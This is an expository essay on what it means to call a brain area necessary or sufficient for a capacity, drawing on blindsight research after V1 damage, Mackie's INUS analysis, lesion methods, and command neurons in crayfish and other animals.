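# Necessary and sufficient conditions for cognitive capacities, and the danger of defining a capacity by its brain area

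## Conditions, capacities and neural substrates

"V1 is necessary for vision" is a typical claim in neuroscience, connecting a brain area with something a creature can do. V1, the primary visual cortex, lies at the back of the brain and is the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Adults who lose V1 report that they are blind in the corresponding part of the visual field, which is why Leopold described V1 as unique among cortical areas. Researchers make similar claims about memory and pain, and these can have important consequences. If an area is necessary for a capacity, then a creature without the area lacks the capacity, and an anatomist could find out whether a fish feels pain by looking at its brain.

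The sentence about V1 is incomplete because it doesn't specify a species, and species differ. *The Evolution of the Pulvinar Complex in Primates* (Kaas and Baldwin, 2019) reviewed experiments on tree shrews, which are close relatives of the primates. After losing V1 on both sides, these animals could still recognise forms and patterns, follow and grasp moving food, and avoid obstacles. Squirrels and rats could also still tell patterns apart. Differences in wiring explain part of this. Nearly all the output cells of the retina in rodents project to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure with its own route to the cortex, compared with about 80% in tree shrews and only 10 to 20% in primates. However, *Evidence That Primary Visual Cortex Is Required for Image, Orientation, and Motion* (Petruno, Clark and Reinagel, 2013) studied a rat that had lost more than 90% of its V1 and concluded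 that rats do need the area for several kinds of discrimination. Although this study used only one rat, the claim that rodents can see without V1 evidently needs qualifying too.

Monkeys and humans also keep more of their vision if they lose V1 early in life, according to Kaas and Baldwin. *More than blindsight* (Mundinano, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a child who suffered damage to both occipital lobes, the region that contains V1, around the time of birth. He could name objects, identify colours and tell faces apart, according to *A young boy missing the visual centre of his brain retains vision*, from ARMI, the Australian research institute where some of the team worked.

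What a subject can do also depends on the circumstances of the test. *Impact of Cerebral Visual Impairments on Motor Skills* describes children, blind from damage to the occipital lobes or the visual pathways, who sometimes fix their gaze on a stimulus in the dark when a sound accompanies it, but often cannot do so in ordinary light. "Vision" also covers many abilities. *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice* notes that mice with V1 silenced can still detect a figure that differs from its background in contrast, but not one that differs only in the orientation or the alignment of its stripes.

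A fuller version of the sentence might be that, in people who lose V1 as adults, the ability to see and report a stationary object under ordinary conditions depends on V1. This claim is much narrower, and the evidence for it is good.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" come from the conditional, a statement of the form "if P then Q". When a conditional is true, P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P. The terms also apply to what happens in the world. Within a stated range of cases, A is sufficient for B if B always occurs when A does, and necessary for B if B never occurs without A.

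A condition can be necessary, sufficient, both or neither. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but not sufficient. Heavy rain is sufficient for a wet lawn but not necessary, since a sprinkler will also wet it. Birth within the sound of Bow Bells is, by the traditional definition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Carrying an umbrella is neither necessary nor sufficient for staying dry. Brain areas often seem to be necessary for a capacity but not sufficient. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* reports on 39 patients with occipital damage who were blind in part of the visual field. Damage to an area called hMT+/V5 severely impaired whatever vision remained there, so the area looked necessary for it. Some patients with an intact hMT+/V5 had no remaining vision, so the area was not sufficient.

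The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, called a stated range of cases a "causal field", and the choice of field can change the answer to a causal question. The virus is a good answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is about human beings in general, but not if it is about people already exposed to the virus, only some of whom fall ill, because the virus is then present throughout the field. On Mackie's working analysis, "S is necessary for T in field F" means that every case of T within F is a case of S, so a single exception inside the field refutes the claim. ffytche and Zeki (2010), in *The primary visual cortex, and feedback to it, are not necessary*, argued that one compelling case of visual awareness without V1 would refute the view that conscious vision requires it, and they offered a patient who was aware of fast-moving stimuli in his blind field. A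 tree shrew that could see without V1 would not refute that view, since the dispute concerns conscious vision in humans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* sets out the standard theory, on which necessity and sufficiency are converses. Saying that P is sufficient for Q means the same as saying that Q is necessary for P. This is because "if P then Q" excludes only the case where P is true and Q is false. Anyone who accepts the conditional can therefore infer that Q is true if P is true, and that P is false if Q is false. For example, if being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

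Causes are a problem for the standard theory. In the linguist James McCawley's example, "If you touch me, I'll scream," the touch is sufficient for the scream, so the theory makes the scream a necessary condition of the touch. This sounds backwards, because it seems to imply that the speaker must scream before anyone can touch her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes a reason why something happened from a reason for thinking that it happened. The touch is the reason why she screams. If she stays silent, that is a reason for thinking that nobody touched her, but it doesn't explain why nobody did.

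Gomes (2009), in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?*, tried to save the standard theory by relabelling its terms. If the touch is a *sufficient cause* of the scream, the scream is a *necessary effect* of the touch, at least in the circumstances the speaker has in mind. Conversely, if someone's pulse goes above 100 only after heavy exercise, the exercise is a necessary cause and the fast pulse is a "sufficient effect", because it is enough to show that the exercise took place. A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Are Converse Relations*, objects that the pulse is sufficient only as evidence, and that Gomes has therefore mixed causal and inferential notions. It proposes treating both relations as purely inferential.

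That proposal is too weak for neuroscience. The same paper discusses kidneys and hearts. If every creature with one has the other, then each is necessary and sufficient for the other on the standard theory, though kidneys do not produce hearts. Likewise, an area that was active whenever an animal saw something would count as necessary for seeing even if it contributed nothing to it. When neuroscientists call an area necessary, they normally mean that the animal would not have seen without it. Mackie linked claims about particular events to statements of that kind, such as "if the short-circuit had not occurred, the house would not have caught fire". Establishing such statements usually takes an intervention, or an accident that serves as one.

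### Three strengths of "necessary"

Even a causal claim about a single species may be stronger or weaker than it looks, because things can be impossible for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with examples: nobody can be both a bachelor and married because of what "bachelor" means, nothing can travel faster than light because of the laws of nature, and you cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked.

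All three kinds occur in claims about the brain. Blindsight is defined as an above-chance response, after V1 damage, to visual stimuli that a person reports not seeing, so V1 damage is necessary for it *by definition*. Someone with an intact V1 who responded to unseen stimuli would have some other condition, whatever its cause. Because the claim is true by definition, no experiment could find an exception to it, and it is not a discovery about the brain.

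Energy is necessary *by the laws of nature* for a neuron to keep firing. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, call this physical necessity and give the example that human life requires oxygen. They include biological laws as well as those of physics, which makes the category rather broad, since biological regularities permit some variation.

If a man loses his left eye, his right optic nerve becomes necessary *in the circumstances* for his sight. It was not necessary when he had two good eyes, although the laws of nature were the same then. On Mackie's later, explicit definition, reproduced in *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, x is necessary in the circumstances for y when x and y are distinct events, both occur, and in those circumstances y would not have occurred without x.

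The evidence suggests that whether vision requires V1 depends on how the brain is wired. In adult humans, most retinal signals reach the cortex through V1, and the other routes carry too little to make up for its loss. Losing V1 has different consequences where evolution or early injury has arranged the routes differently. The evidence therefore does not support treating "V1 is necessary for vision" as a general law. Treating it as a definition would make it a claim about the meaning of "vision" rather than about brains.

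Sufficiency comes in the same strengths. Owen and Guta consider the old philosophical example of pain and the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, though they acknowledge that the example is a poor guide to the physiology. If "firing C-fibres" by definition included being in pain, a scientist could deduce the pain from the firing without asking the patient. Researchers who look for the neural basis of consciousness instead record brain activity, collect reports of experience, and try to match the two, which makes sense only if they have to discover the connection.

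Some philosophers recognise a further kind of necessity, which comes from the nature of a thing. On this view, gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, although people needed chemistry to discover this. Whether anything similar holds for mental capacities is disputed.

### Mackie's INUS condition

Most causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. In Mackie's example, investigators conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. They know the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. They also know it was not sufficient, since there would have been no fire with nothing flammable nearby or with a sprinkler in the right spot.

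Let A be the short-circuit. Let B be everything else that was needed along with it, including absences, such as the lack of a sprinkler. Let C stand for all the other complete ways in which the house could have caught fire. The full cause is then

(A and B) or C.

This whole expression is both necessary and sufficient for the fire. Neither A nor B is sufficient alone. Together they are sufficient but not necessary, because C is also sufficient. The short-circuit is therefore an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, which Mackie calls an INUS condition, after the initials. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, reports that Mackie's 1974 version replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant". The change is an improvement, because a dropped match might have lit the same pile of papers. The short-circuit was therefore replaceable, but without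 it or a substitute the papers would not have burned.

Mackie explains how one can know that A is an INUS condition without being able to list B or C. Suppose the house burned on Tuesday but not on Monday, and the only relevant difference between the days was the short-circuit. No sufficient condition for a fire was complete on Monday. Any sufficient condition that did not involve the short-circuit would also have been incomplete on Tuesday, because nothing else relevant had changed. But some sufficient condition was complete on Tuesday, so it must have included the short-circuit. The argument assumes that fires have some necessary and sufficient condition, however complicated, and that the investigators have not overlooked another difference.

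An experiment has the same form if an animal sees before an operation on V1 but not afterwards. If the surgeon changed nothing else relevant, V1 was part of at least one sufficient condition for seeing, and no other sufficient condition was fully met in that animal at the time of the second test. The result leaves open whether one could be met in other species, in younger animals, or in the same animal a year later. In Mackie's formula, A is a working V1, B includes a working retina and a blood supply, and C includes any route to sight that bypasses V1. Much of the disagreement about V1 is about what, if anything, belongs in C.

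Sometimes A appears in every alternative, so that the full cause has the form "(A and B) or (A and C)". Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. Infection is not sufficient for the disease, because some people are immune, but nobody gets yellow fever without the virus. He adds that this is not a tautology, because one can specify the virus and the disease independently. The same test applies to brain areas. "V1 is necessary for vision" can be a finding only if there is some way other than checking for V1 to tell whether a creature sees.

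### Capacities, substrates and multiple realization

A capacity, such as vision, is something a system can do in suitable circumstances. A pianist keeps the capacity to play while asleep or in a house without a piano. Each time the pianist plays is a performance, which may fail even when the capacity is intact. The mechanism is the set of parts that work together to produce the performances. People could tell the sighted from the blind long before anyone had described V1, so it is possible to know about a capacity without knowing its mechanism.

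A recent experiment shows how a failed performance can be mistaken for a lost capacity. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) trained mice to run towards targets in a virtual environment and then removed V1 from the left side of the brain, which handles the right half of the visual field. When one target appeared on the right and another in the centre, only the right one brought a reward. The operated mice mostly ran to the centre, as if they saw nothing on the right. When the right-hand target appeared alone, they ran to it more often than when both were present, and more often than they ran right when there was no target. They had therefore kept some capacity to locate things on that side, which the first task did not reveal. Bhatla and colleagues infer that the mice had lost conscious vision, though they call it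 "putatively" conscious because no one has direct access to a mouse's experience.

The *neural substrate* of a capacity is the set of brain structures, or the brain activity, that supports it in a given kind of creature. *Multiple realization* occurs when different kinds of physical structure produce the same capacity or mental state, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. Philosophers disagree about how common it is in minds. Owen and Guta describe a possible case within one person, who loses the group of neurons she uses to perceive faces and later perceives them using another group. Whether this ever happens is an empirical question, so the philosopher David Chalmers defined a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal system sufficient, under certain conditions, for a conscious state, and left out "necessary". If a capacity does have several substrates, each may be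 necessary in the creatures that rely on it while none is necessary for the capacity itself.

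## Necessary conditions: what brain damage shows

Most claims that a brain area is necessary for a capacity rest on lesions, meaning lasting damage to part of the brain by injury or by experiment. The usual argument has three premises:

1. A lesion has destroyed the area.
2. The creature has lost the capacity.
3. Nothing else explains the loss.

The conclusion is that the area was necessary for the capacity, at least in that creature at that time. Each premise needs its own evidence.

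Claiming that a lesion has destroyed an area requires knowing which tissue is gone, because tissue that has stopped responding may have done so only temporarily. *Visualizing the blind brain* (Urbanski, Coubard and Bourlon, 2014) describes a study of eight people with strokes affecting V1. Soon after the stroke, V1 on the damaged side did not respond to colour or motion, but at a later scan it responded to colour again.

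To show that a creature has lost a capacity, an experimenter needs a test that the creature would pass if it still had the capacity. The first task that Bhatla and colleagues set their mice was not such a test. The timing of the test also matters, because the stroke patients recovered all or nearly all of their perception of colour and motion within a month.

Ruling out other explanations is usually the hardest part. A surgeon can aim at one area in an animal, but a stroke damages whatever the blocked blood vessel supplied. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, therefore distinguish the critical part of a lesion, which causes the symptom, from incidental parts that accompany it. Nobody can tell them apart in a single patient. Even with many patients, an incidental part may look responsible because strokes often damage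 it along with the critical one. Tissue outside the lesion can also malfunction when it loses its connections, so the cause of a symptom may lie in a region that looks healthy on a scan.

The biologist Paul Grobstein, whom Seghier and Price quote, doubted that lesions could ever prove an area necessary, because the rest of the brain might contain circuits that could do the job but that the lesion has disrupted from a distance. Animals sometimes regain a lost behaviour when an experimenter changes the circumstances or even makes a second lesion, which could not happen if the missing tissue were indispensable. Seghier and Price accept this where the effects of a lesion change over time or differ between individuals, but they think one can infer necessity where the effects are constant. Lesions are better at refuting claims of necessity than at establishing them, because Grobstein's doubt does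 not affect refutations. If an animal has really lost the area and still passes a sound test, then the area was not necessary in that animal.

The case for V1 looked strong on all three premises. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* explains that V1 contains a map of the visual field, so damage at one point in the map causes blindness at the corresponding point in the field. Inattention or general illness would be unlikely to produce such a match. Doctors confirmed the blindness by flashing lights at different points and asking patients to respond when they saw one. This last step was the weak one, because it tested whether patients *said* they saw the lights.

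### Monkeys and patients without V1

Organised research on vision without V1 began in 1967, according to Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, when Lawrence Weiskrantz and his student Nicholas Humphrey studied monkeys after surgery. The best known was Helen, a rhesus monkey who had lost almost all of her striate cortex (V1). Humphrey's *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (1974) reports that over eight years of work with him she regained a limited but effective ability to guide her behaviour by sight. He concluded that she had permanently lost "focal vision", which an animal uses to examine and identify things, but had kept "ambient vision", which it uses to find its way among them. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* notes that she could navigate but could not recognise faces or food. Her ambient vision was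 not apparent at first, so a single test soon after the operation could have led an experimenter to conclude that she had lost it.

Human patients with similar damage said that they were blind. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, recalls that researchers used methods designed for animals and discovered that these patients could still respond to things they said they could not see. The researchers had patients respond to the stimulus, guessing if necessary, instead of asking them what they saw. Pöppel, Held and Frost (1973) asked people with brain wounds to move their eyes towards lights in the blind part of the field, and found that the eye movements depended to some extent on where the light was. Weiskrantz and colleagues (1974) studied DB, who had lost V1 on the right side in an operation and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. DB could nevertheless tell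 apart lines of different orientations, and Xs from Os, as the philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) recounts in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. DB spoke of a "feeling" that a line pointed one way or the other, or that a figure was "smooth" or "jagged". Weiskrantz and his colleagues named the condition "blindsight".

Much of the later research concerns another patient, GY, who lost nearly all of V1 on the left side after a road accident at age eight.

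### Three claims about V1

These experiments show that "V1 is necessary for vision" is ambiguous. It could mean that V1 is necessary for detecting and locating stimuli, for recognising objects, or for consciously seeing.

The claim about *detecting and locating* is false of monkeys, because some can do both after confirmed removal of all of V1. It is probably false of people too. Weiskrantz reports that GY could follow a moving target throughout his blind field and copy its path with his hand. In another experiment, a black disc flashed during one of two intervals and GY had to say which. When he knew where the disc would appear, he was right on 97% of trials at one location and 98% at another.

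This ability is much poorer than ordinary sight. According to Phillips, contrast sensitivity in blindsight is about a hundred times lower. Blindsight also depends on details of the stimulus that hardly matter in ordinary sight. GY performed at chance when a patch of light came on gradually, but almost perfectly when it came on slightly more abruptly. Most patients with V1 damage have shown no blindsight. *Blindsight in Subjects with Homonymous Visual Field Defects* reports it in only one of nine people. These failures do not show that V1 is necessary for detection. Weiskrantz points out that human lesions almost always extend into neighbouring areas, and those areas receive the visual signals that bypass V1.

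The evidence better supports the claim that V1 is necessary for *recognising objects*, at least in those who lose V1 as adults. Helen failed to recognise even food. DB's success with Xs and Os depended on the orientation of their parts. When Weiskrantz matched the orientations in later tests, DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from a rectangle unless the rectangle was very elongated. He also could not say whether two letters in his blind field were the same or different. As some evidence against the claim, Urbanski and colleagues describe a patient, TN, who was blind in the whole visual field after two strokes but could guess whether a face in a photograph had a positive or negative expression, though this requires much less than recognising the face. Damage to neighbouring areas could also explain the patients' failures, which weakens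 the support for V1's necessity.

The claim about *consciously seeing* is the one researchers still dispute, and animal experiments alone are unlikely to settle it. The nineteenth-century neurologist David Ferrier warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot might be a mere reflex (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way*). Cowey and Stoerig came as near as they could to asking monkeys what they experienced. Their monkeys had lost V1 on one side of the brain but could still locate lights very well in the affected half of the visual field. They taught the monkeys to press a "no light" panel whenever nothing appeared in the good half. When they then presented lights in the affected half, the monkeys pressed "no light". Weiskrantz took this as evidence that monkeys have blindsight too, but a monkey might also press that panel if the light looked very unlike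 the lights it had trained with.

### Stray light and spared cortex

All of this assumes that the patients were responding without V1. Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) argued in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* that nobody had established this. Light from a target in the blind field scatters inside the eye, and some of it reaches parts of the retina that still have a working connection to V1. In one experiment, they placed targets within the natural blind spot of people with normal sight, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. These people could use only scattered light, yet they behaved much like blindsight patients.

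The best reply to the scattered-light objection also uses the blind spot. An experimenter can make a light so dim that a blindsight patient never detects it when it falls on the blind spot, which means that too little of it scatters for the patient to detect. Weiskrantz reports that patients still reliably detected such a light when it fell on the blind field around the spot. Scattered light cannot explain these results, though it might explain some early ones.

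Campion and colleagues also suspected that some of V1 had survived in these patients. Fendrich and colleagues later found a man who fitted this suspicion well. A stroke had left him blind on one side, and they searched the blind area using a device that held the image steady on his retina. He detected stimuli above chance in a patch about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, but nowhere around it. He denied seeing anything there. A scan showed a small remnant of V1, though it was unclear whether the remnant corresponded to the patch or to the centre of his gaze, where he could still see. *Islands of residual vision in hemianopic patients* (1997) reported similarly patchy abilities in further patients.

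If remnants of V1 explained every case, blindsight would not be evidence that any capacity can survive without V1. The monkeys are the clearest counterexample, and GY is the clearest human one. He could follow a target across his whole blind field, which would require a great many islands. Weiskrantz and two colleagues tested him with the same kind of image stabiliser and found none. When he watched moving stimuli, a brain scan showed activity in V5, an area that specialises in motion, but not in V1. Urbanski and colleagues list several other studies of patients with blindsight and no measurable activity in V1. Such scans can miss weak activity, so they are weaker evidence than anatomy. Still, the most likely conclusion is that islands explain blindsight in some patients and pathways around V1 explain it in others. These pathways are substantial. The retina sends signals to ten targets in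 the brain, and the fibres that do not lead towards V1 outnumber those of the auditory nerve by five to one.

### Unconscious vision or cautious reports?

The third suggestion in Campion and colleagues' title, "near-threshold vision", has lasted longest. Phillips has developed it into the view that people with blindsight see consciously but very badly, and deny seeing because they are cautious about what they count as seeing.

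His argument draws on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how willing the person is to report it. A stimulus produces an internal signal of varying strength, but noise produces signals too. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the average signal with a stimulus and the average signal without one, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the strength that a signal must reach before the person says "yes". It is zero halfway between the two averages, and a higher value means more caution. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

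P(yes, given a stimulus) = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*).

The criterion has no such effect when a person must choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus. Picking the interval with the stronger signal is enough, and

P(correct choice) = Φ(*d′*/√2).

Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion in a yes-or-no task at 1.867, which is very cautious. If his sensitivity were 1, he would say "yes" to only about 9% of stimuli according to the first formula, but choose the correct interval 76% of the time according to the second. Someone with a single, weak signal could therefore appear to be blind but unusually good at guessing.

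Weiskrantz had answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that a patient's criterion can shift without any change in sensitivity. That reply shows that the patient's ability is real, but it does not answer Phillips, who accepts the ability and disputes only whether the signal behind it is unconscious.

Phillips cites an experiment in which Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many points in GY's blind field. GY hardly responded when they told him to press a button if he *saw* something, but he responded across large parts of the field when they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something. The stimuli were the same, so Phillips infers that the wording had shifted GY's criterion for responding. GY has also compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and once remarked that faint stimuli deserved an awareness score of minus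 one or minus two. Phillips argues that unawareness has no degrees, so GY must have been describing very dim awareness. If GY's experience in the blind field has no colours, shapes or objects, as the behavioural tests suggest, he might sincerely deny that he sees anything. He may also feel some pressure to deny it, because he has taken part in research since early adulthood as a famous example of vision without awareness.

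Some results are harder to explain on this view. Weiskrantz and colleagues gave GY two keys for reporting the direction of a moving spot and two more for reporting whether he had any experience at all, however slight. That instruction should have made his criterion as low as possible. With slow or low-contrast spots, he still reported no experience on many trials while judging the direction well. Azzopardi and Cowey also found that, for stationary stimuli, GY's *sensitivity* was lower in the yes-or-no task than in the choice between intervals, even after the usual mathematical correction. Caution alone cannot produce that difference. Phillips replies that GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, which would make his sensitivity appear lower only in the yes-or-no task. GY's answers did depend on his previous ones, which gives this some support, but Phillips admits that his explanation of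 the variation is speculative. For moving stimuli the two measures agreed, as his view predicts.

### Changing the report scale

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested directly whether the form of the question matters. Their patient, GR, was a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a haemorrhage in the left occipital lobe. They first flashed letters at 50 places on a screen and selected 11 places in the blind quarter where she had noticed at most one letter out of three. They then flashed a triangle, a circle or a square at each place, asked whether GR had seen it, and made her choose which shape it was. Finally, they repeated the experiment but let her choose from four reports instead of two. One of the four, "weak glimpse", meant that something was there but she had no idea what. The table gives her results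 in the blind quarter, for which Brogaard and Gatzia reprint the full counts in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*.

| GR's report | Shape correct | Shape incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| *Two options* | | |
| Seen | 6 | 1 |
| Not seen | 12 | 14 |
| *Four options* | | |
| Clear image | 7 | 0 |
| Almost clear image | 8 | 3 |
| Weak glimpse | 3 | 9 |
| Not seen | 0 | 3 |

When GR had two options for reporting what she saw, she correctly named 12 of the 26 shapes she said she had not seen, and her reports had no statistically significant relation to her accuracy. This is the usual pattern of blindsight. With four options, she said "not seen" only three times, was wrong each time, and was more accurate when she reported a clearer image. When Overgaard and colleagues counted only "clear image" as seeing, the four-option results looked almost the same as the two-option results. They inferred that,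 with only two options, GR had set too high a threshold for saying she had seen a shape.

The experiment is less conclusive than it might seem. With three shapes to choose from, a person guessing at random would get at least 12 out of 26 right about one time in eight, so GR's blindsight was not well established to begin with. She was also right about six of the seven shapes that she reported seeing in the two-option experiment, so her reports and her accuracy may already have been related, in a sample too small to show it. And she practised with the four-option scale, and discussed it with the experimenters, before the final test. Phillips concedes that some of her V1 may have survived, but he cites a similar result from SL, a patient whose lesion had been carefully mapped. When SL had two options, she said she was guessing about some stimuli that she rated as "weak experience" when she had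 four. When she reported no experience, she performed at chance.

Brogaard and Gatzia, Michel and Lau (2021), and Michel (2023) defend the older view, while Skrzypulec (2022) sides with Phillips. Brogaard and Gatzia argue that cautious reporting cannot explain GY's success when he chooses between two intervals, because that procedure removes the effect of the criterion. This does not seem to answer Phillips. He agrees that the procedure measures sensitivity without bias, but a correct choice does not show whether the signal behind it was conscious.

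Brogaard and Gatzia's argument about colour is better. GY could say whether a patch was red or green, but he judged by the strength of a feeling he had when it appeared. If the experimenter uncovered the patch slowly, or GY opened his eyes after it was already there, he could no longer tell. Brogaard and Gatzia compare him to someone at a football match who picks out the Swedish fans by their blue and yellow face paint, and who sees the paint but does not see that the fans are Swedish. They argue that GY is likewise conscious of something happening but not of its colour, so his perception of colour is unconscious. Phillips would agree that GY has no experience of colour, but would doubt that he perceives colour at all. On Phillips's account, GY notices only that one event stands out more than another. They disagree about whether responding to the wavelength of light, without any experience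 of colour, counts as perceiving colour.

Whether V1 is necessary depends on the answers to such questions. If GY's responses to faint or slow stimuli are unconscious, his case supports the claim that people need V1 to see those stimuli consciously. If Phillips is right, GY does see them consciously, and V1 is not necessary for that, although it may still be necessary for seeing shapes and colours. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of capacity. GR failed to see 26 of 33 shapes in her blind field according to her answers to a yes-or-no question, but only three according to her answers on the four-point scale. An investigator who used only the yes-or-no question would conclude that she had lost most of her conscious vision there.

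## Sufficient conditions: what stimulation shows

Experimenters test whether part of a nervous system is sufficient for an effect by activating it, usually with a small electric current, and seeing whether the effect follows. One of the clearest results comes from the crayfish, which escapes from predators by flipping its tail. Two pairs of unusually thick nerve fibres, the giant fibres, run along its nerve cord. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (2022) describes how the physiologist C. A. G. Wiersma separated these fibres from the surrounding tissue in 1938 and stimulated them individually. A single pulse to any of the four made the tail flex, and the response was all or nothing.

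In an intact crayfish, a sharp tap near the head fires the medial pair of giant neurons, which drives the animal backwards. A tap on the abdomen fires the lateral pair, which pitches it upwards and forwards. The tail flip begins about four milliseconds after the tap. Wiersma and a colleague later introduced the term "command neuron", based on the idea that activity in one cell could set off a whole natural behaviour.

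### Command neurons

By the 1970s researchers were using the term loosely. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, complained that many of them called a cell a command neuron merely because stimulating it evoked some response, whether or not it had that role in the animal's normal life. They proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they offered three tests:

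1. Record from the neuron while a stimulus produces the behaviour, to find out how the neuron normally fires.
2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour occurs.

The third test depends on the first, because a cell that an experimenter drives much harder than usual might have effects that it never has otherwise.

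Recording, blocking and stimulation experiments all support the view that the crayfish's lateral giant fibres trigger its escape flip. Wine and Krasne recorded from freely moving crayfish in 1972 and found that sharp taps to the abdomen fired these fibres and sent the animal upwards and forwards. In 1981 Olson and Krasne injected a current that kept the fibres from firing, and a stimulus that would normally have caused a flip then produced no motor activity. Wiersma had already shown that stimulating the fibres produces a flip.

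But the fibres meet the criteria only if the behaviour is the fast, stereotyped flip. Crayfish can also flip their tails without an impulse in any giant fibre. These flips start after about a fifth of a second, vary in direction, and mostly follow threats that build up gradually. When dragonfly nymphs attacked young crayfish, the crayfish escaped 44 to 50% of the time if the attack triggered a giant fibre, but only 20% if it triggered the slower system. Crayfish that the nymphs had already caught often struggled free with a series of slower flips. The giant fibres are therefore necessary for one kind of escape but not for escape in general. The same problem arose with V1, where the answer depended on whether "vision" meant detecting things or recognising them.

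Kupfermann and Weiss's own candidate command neuron, a giant cell in the sea slug *Aplysia*, failed the stimulation test. The cell connected to many other neurons and even sent branches to muscles. But in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990), they recalled that stimulating it never evoked any behaviour and could only modify activity already under way.

The Mauthner cells of fish fail the removal test. A fish has two of these cells, and a single impulse in one of them bends the body into a C shape at the start of an escape. *The archerfish predictive C-start* cites a series of experiments in which researchers destroyed the cells and at least some escapes remained just as fast and powerful.

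A subtler problem is that a neuron might be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity for the Functional Dissection of Neural Circuits* describes a search for command neurons in fruit flies engineered so that a change in temperature switched on particular cells. In one strain, this produced the entire feeding sequence, from extending the proboscis to withdrawing it. A single pair of neurons can control fly feeding, but Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, point out that activating either neuron might be enough to start feeding, while preventing it might require silencing both.

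Kupfermann and Weiss used the term "command system" for a group of neurons that passes the tests together although its members fail individually. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* proposes one in young zebrafish. Stimulating single cells in the group could make a fish hunt when there was no prey, and destroying the cells impaired hunting. An impairment is weaker evidence of necessity than a complete loss, but it shows that the cells contribute to normal hunting. Command neurons in the strict sense seem to be rare. Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) reports a count of only three, all in invertebrates.

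### Sufficient given conditions C

Even in the crayfish, an impulse in a giant fibre is sufficient for a flip only when the motor nerves, the muscles and whatever else the flip requires are working. Wiersma's main result is accurate only with this condition, since he found that stimulating a giant fibre produced no flip after he cut the nerve roots that connect the nerve cord to the tail muscles.

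Every stimulation result needs a clause like this. Its general form is

N is sufficient for B given conditions C,

where C specifies the range of cases. The impulse is at best an INUS condition, one non-redundant part of a larger condition that is sufficient.

Some of what belongs in C is too obvious to mention. Grace Lindsay (2025), in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, gives the example of a part of the brainstem that researchers called necessary and sufficient for producing the structure of mouse cries. A mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs to cry, but stating this would be uninformative. Other conditions are easy to overlook, such as the presence of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neural circuits respond and can drastically alter the effect of a signal. Experimenters seldom know the chemical state of the circuits between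 the cells they stimulate and the behaviour they observe.

The animal's recent history can also belong in C. *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated Determines the Type of Feeding Motor Program in Aplysia* (Evans, Barry and colleagues, 2021) discusses a neuron that can trigger the motor pattern for taking in food. The pattern is poorly defined the first few times an experimenter stimulates the neuron, but becomes more clearly ingestive as the stimulation continues. Whether the neuron is sufficient for that pattern therefore depends partly on its recent stimulation.

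The list of conditions generally gets longer the farther the stimulation is from the muscles. A tap that would make a free crayfish flip may not do so if someone is holding the animal, because signals from the brain then make the giant fibres harder to fire. Stimulating the fibre directly bypasses this obstacle, which is one reason sufficiency claims work well for the crayfish. Much more can intervene between a region of the human cortex and something a person says or does.

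A structure can also be sufficient for something, given C, without being necessary for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Researchers had argued in several studies that animals could retrieve memories without it, yet activating it can be enough to trigger retrieval. Anyone who relied only on the removal experiments could have missed this.

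### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

About 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience use the phrase "necessary and sufficient", according to the *Nature* editorial *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). *“Necessary and sufficient” in biology is not necessarily necessary* (Yoshihara and Yoshihara, 2018) argued that biologists usually misapply it. In logic, if A is necessary and sufficient for B, then neither occurs without the other. The editorial illustrates the complaint with a gene called *eyeless*. Flies need *eyeless* to develop a retina, and biologists often also call it sufficient, because switching it on in the wrong part of a fly can make an extra eye grow there. But the gene cannot build an eye without many other genes.

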